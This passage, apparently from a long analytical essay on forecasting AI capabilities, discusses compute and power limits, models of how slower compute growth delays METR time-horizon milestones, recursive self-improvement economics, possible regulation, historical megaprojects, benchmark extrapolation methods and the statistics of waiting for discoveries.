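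Developers also have to turn money into computing hardware. In 2024, Epoch AI asked how large a training run would be technically feasible by 2030, considering each physical limit separately.

| Limit | Largest feasible run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across a network of US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
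| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Extra chips can't remove latency, the unavoidable delay as calculations pass through a network one layer after another. Epoch AI's overall estimate was 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips.

Kaplan's figure of under 10^26 operations for most of Anthropic's 2026 models leaves room for a 2,000-fold increase before training runs reach that ceiling. The increase would take five and a half years at fourfold annual growth, so the ceiling is unlikely to hold AI back in 2027 or 2028. The total supply of chips is a more immediate constraint, because developers also need chips for experiments and customers.

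The supply of computing capacity is growing fast, but its growth has slowed. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Some of the data suggest a further slowdown, though it isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Growth in the largest data centres may also pause. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But in the schedule that Epoch AI published in June 2026, no site was due to beat SpaceX's Colossus 2 from July 2026 until October 2027, when a new site would less than double the record. At the previous pace, the record would have more than quadrupled in those 15 months. Two larger sites should follow within three months if their builders keep to schedule. Developers can also spread one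 training run across several sites, so this gap is more a warning about construction than a limit on models.

Developers have little room left to increase training compute by lengthening training runs. Epoch AI found that run length had been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which accounted for around a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A run longer than about nine months makes little sense, because better chips and methods arrive before it finishes. If the trend continues, runs will reach that length around 2027.

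Construction time may matter more than any of these limits. Epoch AI's analysis of lead times assumes that investors won't risk a trillion dollars at once, but will fund one step and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Each step also takes longer than the last. Renting a few hundred chips takes days and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, while a data centre takes one to two years and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. On that basis, the trillion-dollar cluster that OpenAI's trend implied for around 2030 would be delayed until around 2035.

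So far the labs have exceeded this forecast. It assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Data centers can also be built quickly, as xAI showed by finishing the first Colossus in 122 days. OpenAI and Anthropic have been taking a larger share of the world's chips too, but that share can't keep growing indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's plans imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year to the end of 2027, a mild slowdown from threefold, if its "low double-digit" target for gigawatts of capacity means 12.

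### How much delay a slowdown would cause

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned slower growth in compute into later dates. Their model has two parts:

time horizon = F(A × C)

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is the gain from better algorithms, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The exponent λ sets how much running more experiments helps. The larger β is, the more quickly improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better.

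If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Halving the growth rate of both kinds of compute therefore also halves the growth rate of algorithms. METR's time horizons and OpenAI's compute had both grown exponentially for years, which fits a function F that turns each doubling of effective compute into a fixed number of doublings of the time horizon. With such a function, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

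A slowdown delays distant milestones much more than near ones. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 arrives one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 arrives four years late. Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its own spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The projected date at which AI completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate moved from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years.

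The evidence for the model is reasonable but limited. The model requires AI systems built with the same methods but different amounts of compute to fall on a straight line when both quantities are plotted as logarithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open AI systems, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. The line flattened somewhat for the largest systems. If the flattening is real, the delays are longer, and even week-long tasks come seven years late instead of two.

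If flat spending meant that compute grew 1.4-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold, the model implies that the logarithm of compute would grow at a little over a third of the earlier rate. A time horizon that had been doubling every seven months, the long-run average in Whitfill and colleagues' data, would then double about every 19 months. Most people would still call that fast, but a forecaster who had assumed the old rate would predict ambitious milestones years too early.

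METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicts that slower compute growth would have a smaller effect, because companies short of compute would put more effort into algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues found that treating human researchers as a separate input made little difference. With OpenAI's staff growing at its usual rate, halving compute growth still cut time-horizon growth by about 45%. Their main model assumes that AI systems won't do so much of the research that labour, rather than compute, determines the rate of progress.

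### Ideas that get harder to find

The exponent β stands for an old observation that progress takes more and more research to sustain. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) measured how much research it took to keep up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They divided the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number had to be about 18 times as large in 2014 as in the early 1970s to keep up the same rate of doubling. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine.

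This result, which people often cite as a reason to expect AI progress to fade, also gives some reason to expect it to continue. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. Moore's law held for decades because the industry kept hiring. If AI research is similar, progress will continue while effort grows exponentially and will slow once that growth stops. Diminishing returns are therefore most dangerous when combined with a shortage of money.

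AI itself may supply the extra effort. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham consider this possibility in a note on the economics of recursive self-improvement (METR, 2026). Recursive self-improvement is the feedback by which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. They don't use it as a technical term, because some people apply it to any feedback and others only to explosive growth. They ask how strong the feedback is and whether it could sustain an acceleration.

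In Whitfill's earlier model with Snodin and Becker, when AI labour grows in step with A and compute for experiments stays fixed, progress speeds up without limit only if α × λ/β is greater than 1, where α is labour's share in producing new ideas. Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI of about 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β. The product is about 0.64, so each round of improvement would help with the next, but by less each time.

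That number could be wrong in many ways. It is based on the assumption that better AI is like having more workers of the same quality, but better AI may also produce better ideas. METR calls the effect of greater capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in its model. It lists ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, compute and experiments, but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. It concludes that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

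Much depends on whether researchers can make up for scarce compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour could readily replace compute. When they used the same data but assumed that experiments near the frontier need more compute as models grow, the two became complements, so a million AI researchers with no extra chips would soon be waiting for results. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is more optimistic that labour can make up for scarce compute, but it is presented as a rough note.

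Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent doing research to a robot that helps pick apples. It can clear the low branches quickly, but its speed there is weak evidence of how it will do higher up the tree. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, made a much older argument that designing better machines may resemble chess, where each further gain in skill takes far more computation. Self-improvement would then continue at barely more than a steady pace. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that runaway growth requires the time each round of self-improvement takes to shrink towards zero. Training runs that last months are an obvious obstacle.

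This break is the hardest to use in a forecast because of its timing. METR's 2025 paper expected substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, and Cotra forecast that they would reach about 24 hours during 2026. AI labour may therefore already be speeding up progress while diminishing returns slow it down. For the next year or two, a forecaster can't do much better than assume that the two effects roughly cancel and allow for a wide error in either direction.

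### A deliberate slowdown

A law or an agreement could also require developers to slow down. As of early December 2026, the United States has no such law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports on a more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development.

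Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong legislation has become much more likely, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. According to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that month that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in the summer of 2027, most of it would not apply until about the start of 2029.

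A serious accident could shorten that schedule, because frightened governments can act within weeks. The effect on progress would depend as much on what they restricted as on when. Casar has called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would not restrict chips or ordinary training runs, but it would remove the main way to offset diminishing returns.

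A pause in America seems likely to slow AI progress worldwide, though some people expect China to take over the frontier with barely any slowdown. Chinese developers would keep working and would gain ground, but with far less compute than the Americans had been using. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Some forecasts, such as the one by Lifland and colleagues, assume no such slowdown, so readers have to allow for one themselves. If a capability has a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown strict enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 56%.

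### Money and deadlines in earlier programmes

All four risks concern whether the inputs will remain available and keep producing progress. A more direct objection is that large sums have failed to produce technology on schedule before. Five well-known programmes show that the record is mixed.

| Programme | Target | Result | What already worked at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (1961) | A person on the Moon by the end of the decade | July 1969 | Rockets had carried people into space |
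| Human Genome Project (1990) | The human genome within 15 years, for $3 billion | 2003, for about $2.7 billion, with some 8% unread | Chemists could read short stretches of DNA |
| Fifth Generation (Japan, 1982) | Computers that reason and converse, within about ten years | Working parallel machines, but no such conversation | Logic programs solved narrow problems |
| Google's driverless car | Ready for the public by about 2020 | Service in part of one city's suburbs in 2020 | Test cars handled ordinary traffic |
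| ITER, a fusion reactor (2006) | First operation in 2016 | Now planned for 2034 | Smaller reactors produced brief fusion reactions |

These cases were chosen because they are famous, so the two successes in five in the table don't give a reliable success rate. They are more useful for examining what spending could achieve.

Apollo and the genome project both started with a method that worked on a small scale. Engineers in 1961 didn't know how to land on the Moon, but no part of the journey required new physics. The genome project's managers could count the DNA letters they had read and track the cost of each, which kept falling. In both cases, managers measured something very close to what they had promised. The genome project's medical benefits, which nobody could count in the same way, came more slowly than many of its supporters had hoped.

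Japan's Fifth Generation project spent about $400 million over a decade on computers that could draw logical inferences at great speed. Its engineers built them, but the project relied on the mistaken assumption, for which there was hardly any evidence, that fast inference would produce understanding of ordinary language. AI sceptics most often have this failure in mind, but it is the one that least resembles today's AI, because current systems already converse, write programs and prove theorems, and they have improved over many increases in scale.

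Fusion is a more awkward comparison, because fusion researchers also had measured returns. From about 1970 to the late 1990s, their main measure of performance, which combines the density, temperature and confinement time of the fuel, doubled roughly every two years. Then the next step required a machine so large that dozens of countries had to share it, and progress on that measure nearly stopped while they built it. Epoch AI expects long lead times to slow AI too, but less than they slowed fusion. Fusion is a limited test of what money can do, though, because American planners in 1976 tied their dates to specific budgets that Congress never provided. An AI developer also doesn't have to wait a decade for one machine, since it can sell this year's model and try another idea on smaller computers.

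Driverless cars came late despite having money, measured returns and working prototypes. In 2015 the head of Google's project said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16. By 2020 the company, by then called Waymo, was offering fully driverless rides to the public only around Phoenix. The cars had handled most roads for years, but they still needed work on rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A car that copes with 99% of journeys still needs a driver. The sceptics who said the technology would never work were also wrong, since by 2025 Waymo was selling more than 250,000 rides a week.

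How closely AI resembles these programmes depends on the forecast. Predicting that scores will keep rising on some benchmark is like the genome project, because developers can measure exactly what they are trying to improve. Predicting that companies will let AI do their accounts without supervision is closer to the driverless car. Better average performance is weak evidence of when that will happen, and a forecaster would do better to find out how often the system fails now and what failure rate would be acceptable.

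## Projecting a measured trend forward

A forecaster can measure how often an AI system fails now and project how quickly it will improve. To do this, the forecaster chooses a measure, finds a scale on which its history looks like a straight line, and fits the line. The forecaster must also decide which years to fit, set the threshold that counts as the event, and carry the error from each step through to the final date. Fitting the line is easy, and when forecasters with the same data disagree, it is usually about which years to fit and where to set the threshold.

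### From timed people to a time horizon

The main example is METR's time horizon, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. The professionals know as little about the project as the AI does, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours and someone who already knew the code could finish faster.

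METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Todd puts the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours for 50% success and one hour for 80%, which makes k about 0.53. On that curve, the model has a 90% chance of success only on tasks that take a person about 13 minutes, but about a 20% chance on tasks that take a month. Both figures depend on the shape of the curve, and a month-long task is far longer than any METR had tested.

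A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The first four readings below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision that used more tasks. The last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

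| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's measured time horizon rose 55% in the revision because METR changed the tasks, not because the model changed. The most recent reading is second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

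### Turning a horizon into a date

If a horizon doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises in a straight line. METR found that this exponential trend fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than steady linear growth, and better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. The wait for any target is then

wait = log₂(target / current horizon) × doubling time

The projection starts at 16 hours because METR has warned that measurements above that were unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026. A work-month is about 167 hours and a work-year about 2,000.

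| Target at 50% success | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| Work-year | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |

Using the slower trend adds 10 months to the wait for a work-month and 21 months to the wait for a work-year. Raising the threshold from a work-month to a work-year adds 14 months on the faster trend and 25 on the slower one. The threshold therefore matters at least as much as the trend, though people argue about it much less.

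The forecast also depends on the success rate required. In April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half, 6.8 doublings short of a work-month. Reaching a work-month at 80% success would take 27 months on the fast trend or 48 on the slow one, almost as long as reaching a work-year at 50%.

Nobody has measured what horizon AI must reach for an event such as the automation of AI research. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, thought that automation might start to speed up research substantially once AI could do month-long tasks at 80% success. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought this required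 from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The cut removes 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at his estimated doubling time of four months. It may be right, but it is a judgement about what the job requires, which can't be determined from the horizon data.

The forecast date must also reflect uncertainty in the starting point. A work-month was five doublings away if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, but 1.3 doublings away if it was 66 hours, so on the fast trend the wait could be anything from five to 20 months. Starting from a line fitted through many models narrows this range because their individual errors partly cancel.

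Errors that affect every model don't cancel out. METR treats its figures for how long tasks take people as exact, so *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would shift the forecast date by about five months on the fast trend and eight on the slow one. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would make the forecast dates slightly earlier. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time itself.

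### The choice forecasters faced in 2025

METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress seemed to have sped up in 2024, but the evidence came from only a handful of models, and a forecaster had to decide how much weight to give it.

In August 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt estimated doubling times of 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He thought the fast pace in 2025 might have been a single jump when o3 arrived, with progress closer to the old rate since then. He therefore expected an intermediate doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years, which would bring a two-week (80-hour) horizon around the start of 2028. Going from 2.3 hours to 80 hours takes 5.1 doublings, or about two years and five months at 170 days each.

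The faster trend continued. Greenblatt's 2026 follow-up, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, puts the doubling time in 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. His 170-day trend would have reached a 40-hour horizon around July 2027, but GPT-6 Astra apparently reached one by November 2026. Some of that gap exists because METR changed its tasks. If the projection starts from the revised figure for GPT-5 (3.6 hours), it reaches 40 hours around March 2027, still later than GPT-6 Astra apparently did.

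In METR's revised data, the horizon's doubling time depends heavily on which years are included. It was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. At those rates, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.6, 7 or 17 in a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the choice more systematically by fitting eight kinds of trend to early data, checking how well each predicted the following months, then adding the next model and repeating the test. On three of four measures, including METR's, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. A single line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Several accelerating curves also did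 well on the individual measures, so the test supports a speedup but doesn't establish its exact rate.

A few measurements showing faster progress can easily be noise. They deserve more weight when they have an identifiable cause, such as reasoning models, and that cause still has room to grow. In August 2025, reasoning models had been around for almost a year, and developers were still rapidly expanding the reinforcement learning behind them. With hindsight, Greenblatt should have given the recent trend more weight, although it was sensible to keep some on the older one.

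### When the older rate might return

The speedup should fade once its cause can no longer grow faster than total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted for this reason that the doubling time would return to seven months during 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. No such slowdown had appeared by November, when the horizon was reportedly still doubling every 3.6 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as before.

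The 80% horizon supported the slowdown prediction more, at least early in the year. One reader of the essay noticed that the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after o3. Todd found Opus 4.6 slightly above the recent trend at 50% success, but on it or slightly below at 80%. The 80% horizon may have been the better guide because it involves shorter tasks, and METR had more of those with measured human times.

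If growth returned to the old rate, the earlier gains would remain, but the horizon would reach distant targets later. Two years of 3.5-month doublings leave the horizon about ten times as long as two years of seven-month doublings would. Suppose the horizon starts at 16 hours, doubles every four months for a year, and then doubles every seven months. It would reach a work-month after 15 months and a work-year after 40. With four-month doublings throughout, it would take 14 and 28 months.

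Because single readings are so uncertain, one disappointing model is weak evidence that the rate has changed. It would be much stronger evidence if two or three leading models in a row fell below the fast line at both success rates. Slower growth in compute would be a reason to expect a change in the rate even before it appeared in the readings.

The trend could also steepen. Greenblatt argued that later doublings may be easier, because an AI that can notice and correct its own mistakes can keep working on a task of any length. In 2025 he gave a 10% to 15% chance that this would make doublings twice as fast on average before AI could do month-long tasks at 80% success. He reported that Kokotajlo put the chance at about 35%. A reader of Todd's article objected that junior programmers who can handle several weeks' work don't automatically become as good as senior ones at guiding a project for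 years. The objection is fair, but it is based on people, and AI may not find the same tasks hard.

### Scores that stop at 100%

A time horizon has no obvious upper limit, but most benchmark scores do. A straight line fitted to rising percentage scores will eventually predict a score above 100%. It also makes an early rise from 2% to 4% look trivial compared with a rise from 10% to 20%, though the two may be about equally large steps.

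Odds show why. A model that scores 2% gets one question right for every 49 it gets wrong, and at 4% it gets one right for every 24 wrong, so its odds have roughly doubled. Going from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25. A logistic fit draws a straight line through the logarithm of the odds, where p is the score as a fraction:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × time

If progress is steady on this scale, the odds double at regular intervals. One doubling takes a score from 2% to 4%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%. The curve flattens near the top because few questions are left to get right, so the flattening doesn't show that AI progress has slowed.

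The best score on FrontierMath, for example, rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% a year later. A straight line through these scores predicts about 70% for September 2026, and a logistic curve predicts about 91%. The actual score was 94%. But the logistic curve would have predicted only about 54% if the forecaster had started from the score of about 25% that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024.

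Many tests also have a floor above zero and a ceiling below 100%. Someone who guesses on a four-option test will score about 25%, and errors in the answer key might cap the score at 95%. Epoch AI corrects for both limits in WeirdML by subtracting the guessing rate and dividing by the remaining range. On the four-option test, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 50%. A forecaster who ignored the ceiling would wrongly expect models to eventually score 99%.

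The logistic curve works much less well when nobody knows its upper limit. METR decided against using one for the growth of time horizons because it had seen no slowdown. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can imply very different upper limits.

### When the hard tasks run out

METR saw that its tasks were approaching saturation. In January 2026 it went from 14 to 31 tasks estimated to take a person at least eight hours, but it had measured human times for only five of them.

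Opus 4.6 arrived the following month. Cotra reports that it solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Its confidence interval was so wide largely because few tasks were hard enough to show the limit of its ability. Todd estimated about 40 hours for Mythos based on its scores on other benchmarks, although the longest task in the set took only 30.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Calibrating such tasks takes a lot of skilled labour, because timing three people on one work-month task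 takes three months of work and a useful test needs many tasks.

Very long tasks may also differ in kind from short ones because they are easier to divide. Cotra points out that a month-long software project splits quite naturally among several people, while debugging one failing test does not. If AI agents can reliably complete 80-hour pieces and keep good records, a team of them might manage projects of almost any size, and "time horizon" would mean little. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to complete it. Forecasts of work-year horizons therefore extend the trend into a range where METR has little data and where the measure itself may not work.

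### Combining many benchmarks

Composite indices partly solve the problem of saturation. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks, by Todd's count, using a method from exam design called item response theory. Epoch AI gives the equation for a similar index of mathematics:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% for a model one unit better and 88% for a model two units better. Results from models tested on both old, easy benchmarks and new, hard ones put the benchmarks on a common scale. That scale can extend beyond any one saturated benchmark, as long as someone keeps writing harder ones.

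The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. On the mathematics index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Even the gaps between models depend on the assumed curve and the available benchmarks, and people design new benchmarks to separate the models that exist at the time.

Whether a model looks ahead of trend also depends on which models it is compared with. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos appeared to make about six months of progress in two. When outsiders converted its score to Epoch AI's scale and plotted it beside other companies' models, it was roughly on trend. Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on the index, so some of the jump may have been catching up.

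Epoch AI also cautions that the measures on which it found a speedup are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so the index and METR's horizon are less independent than they look. An index score has no natural threshold either, so anyone forecasting when AI could run a payroll department must still work out what score those tasks would require.

### Tidy tasks and real work

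METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, even if many grow at similar rates. A forecaster who uses the software trend to predict something else therefore needs a conversion factor, which is often less certain than the trend.

AIs have longer horizons on work that is easy to check. Greenblatt estimates in the Redwood Research post that 50% horizons are about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas as on METR's tasks, though he had expected a factor of about four. On such work an AI can write its own tests and keep revising until the program passes, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result.

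Judgement is harder to check, and AI does worse at it. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

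Estimates of the gap on everyday work vary widely. In early 2026, Greenblatt thought that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the gap was not growing rapidly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used later data from OpenAI and Google and found a much larger gap. At 80% success, the horizons inferred for the same models from the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes, and 41 times as long as Google's.

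Part of the disagreement may come from the success rate. If 15% of the tasks employees assign are impossible, perhaps because the instructions are wrong, an AI must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. A few bad tasks can therefore shorten an 80% horizon a lot while hardly affecting a 50% one. Naam is also comparing company data with horizons that were inferred from an index rather than measured directly by METR. But OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, so there is a gap even if 33 is too high.

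If the gap stayed at 33-fold, or about five doublings, AI would reach a given horizon on real work 20 months after the date inferred from benchmarks on the fast trend, and 35 months after it on the slow one. Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026. If it keeps widening, adding a fixed delay to the benchmark date will still give a date that is too early.

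## Why a particular breakthrough is hard to date

Trends in AI are smooth partly because each one combines many small advances. A model's score on a composite index reflects thousands of choices about data, training and engineering, and when some work less well than expected, others usually work better. Suppose a field makes 100 small improvements a year on average, arriving at random. The yearly total will nearly always fall between 80 and 120, so a forecast of 100 will rarely be far off. But when a forecaster has to predict the date of one particular improvement, the other improvements can't offset the error.

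Many AI forecasts mix predictions about a total with predictions about particular discoveries. A forecast that programming scores will keep rising concerns a total, but a forecast that AI will run a company by 2032 may also depend on one or two discoveries that nobody has made yet. Extending the trend in past scores doesn't show whether it does.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. Because the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, he concluded that nobody can predict the course of history where it depends on new knowledge. His claim about knowledge is close to a point of logic, since anyone who could say today what people will first learn tomorrow would already know it today. Alasdair MacIntyre later gave the example of someone in the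 Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, they have to describe a wheel, and in doing so they invent it.

This argument is good against predicting what a discovery will contain but much weaker against estimating when it will come. Mathematicians knew exactly what would count as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years before they had one. AI milestones are similar, because forecasters define them by what a system can do and leave open how it works.

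People can estimate how often discoveries happen without knowing what those discoveries will be. Davidson (2021) reports in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that AI Impacts collected notable mathematical conjectures and found that an unsolved one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. Someone who couldn't prove any of the conjectures could have worked out that figure by counting.

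Popper's argument still leaves forecasters with a difficulty. How long a discovery takes depends on how hard the missing piece is, and they usually can't judge that without knowing what it is. They have to estimate a rate from other discoveries instead, and people can reasonably disagree about which ones are comparable.

### The mathematics of waiting

The simplest model of a discovery gives it a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the rate is λ per year, then

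chance of success within t years = 1 − e^(−λt)

At a rate of 0.2 a year, the average wait is five years and the median is 3.5. The chance of success within one year is 18%. The central 90% of waits range from about 0.3 to 15 years. So even a forecaster who knew the rate exactly, which nobody ever does, couldn't say whether the discovery would take a few months or 15 years.

Oddly, the model also implies that the expected remaining wait stays the same however long you have already waited. A reader of *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), an essay by the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls before every roll, even the one that succeeds. Similarly, someone who says "about five years away" every year until the discovery arrives may have given the correct expected wait each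 time.

More spending raises the rate of discovery, but probably less than proportionally, since researchers duplicate each other's work and pick the easiest ideas first. If the rate grows as the square root of spending, a tenfold increase in spending raises a rate of 0.2 a year to about 0.63, and the chance of success within a year rises from 18% to 47%. The discovery is still slightly more likely than not to take longer than a year.

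The table shows this case and two others.

| Situation | Chance within a year | Median wait | Central 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery, rate 0.2 | 18% | 3.5 years | 0.3 to 15 years |
| The same with tenfold spending, rate 0.63 | 47% | 1.1 years | 0.1 to 4.7 years |
| Rate equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.38 | 17% | 5.8 years | 0.3 to 115 years |
| Five discoveries in a row, each at rate 1 | 0.4% | 4.7 years | 2 to 9 years |

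In the last row, each discovery takes a year on average, so the average total is five years, the same as in the first row. But the interval is much narrower, because slow and fast steps partly cancel out. A milestone that needs many modest steps is therefore easier to date than one that needs a single large step.

Research groups may also try many routes at once, and if any one of them would be enough, their rates add up. Fifty teams with a rate of 0.02 per year each have a combined rate of 1 per year, which gives a 63% chance of success within a year and 95% within three. But this assumes that the teams succeed or fail independently. If all fifty need the same missing idea, they are much closer to one large team than to fifty small ones, and outsiders often can't tell which is the case.

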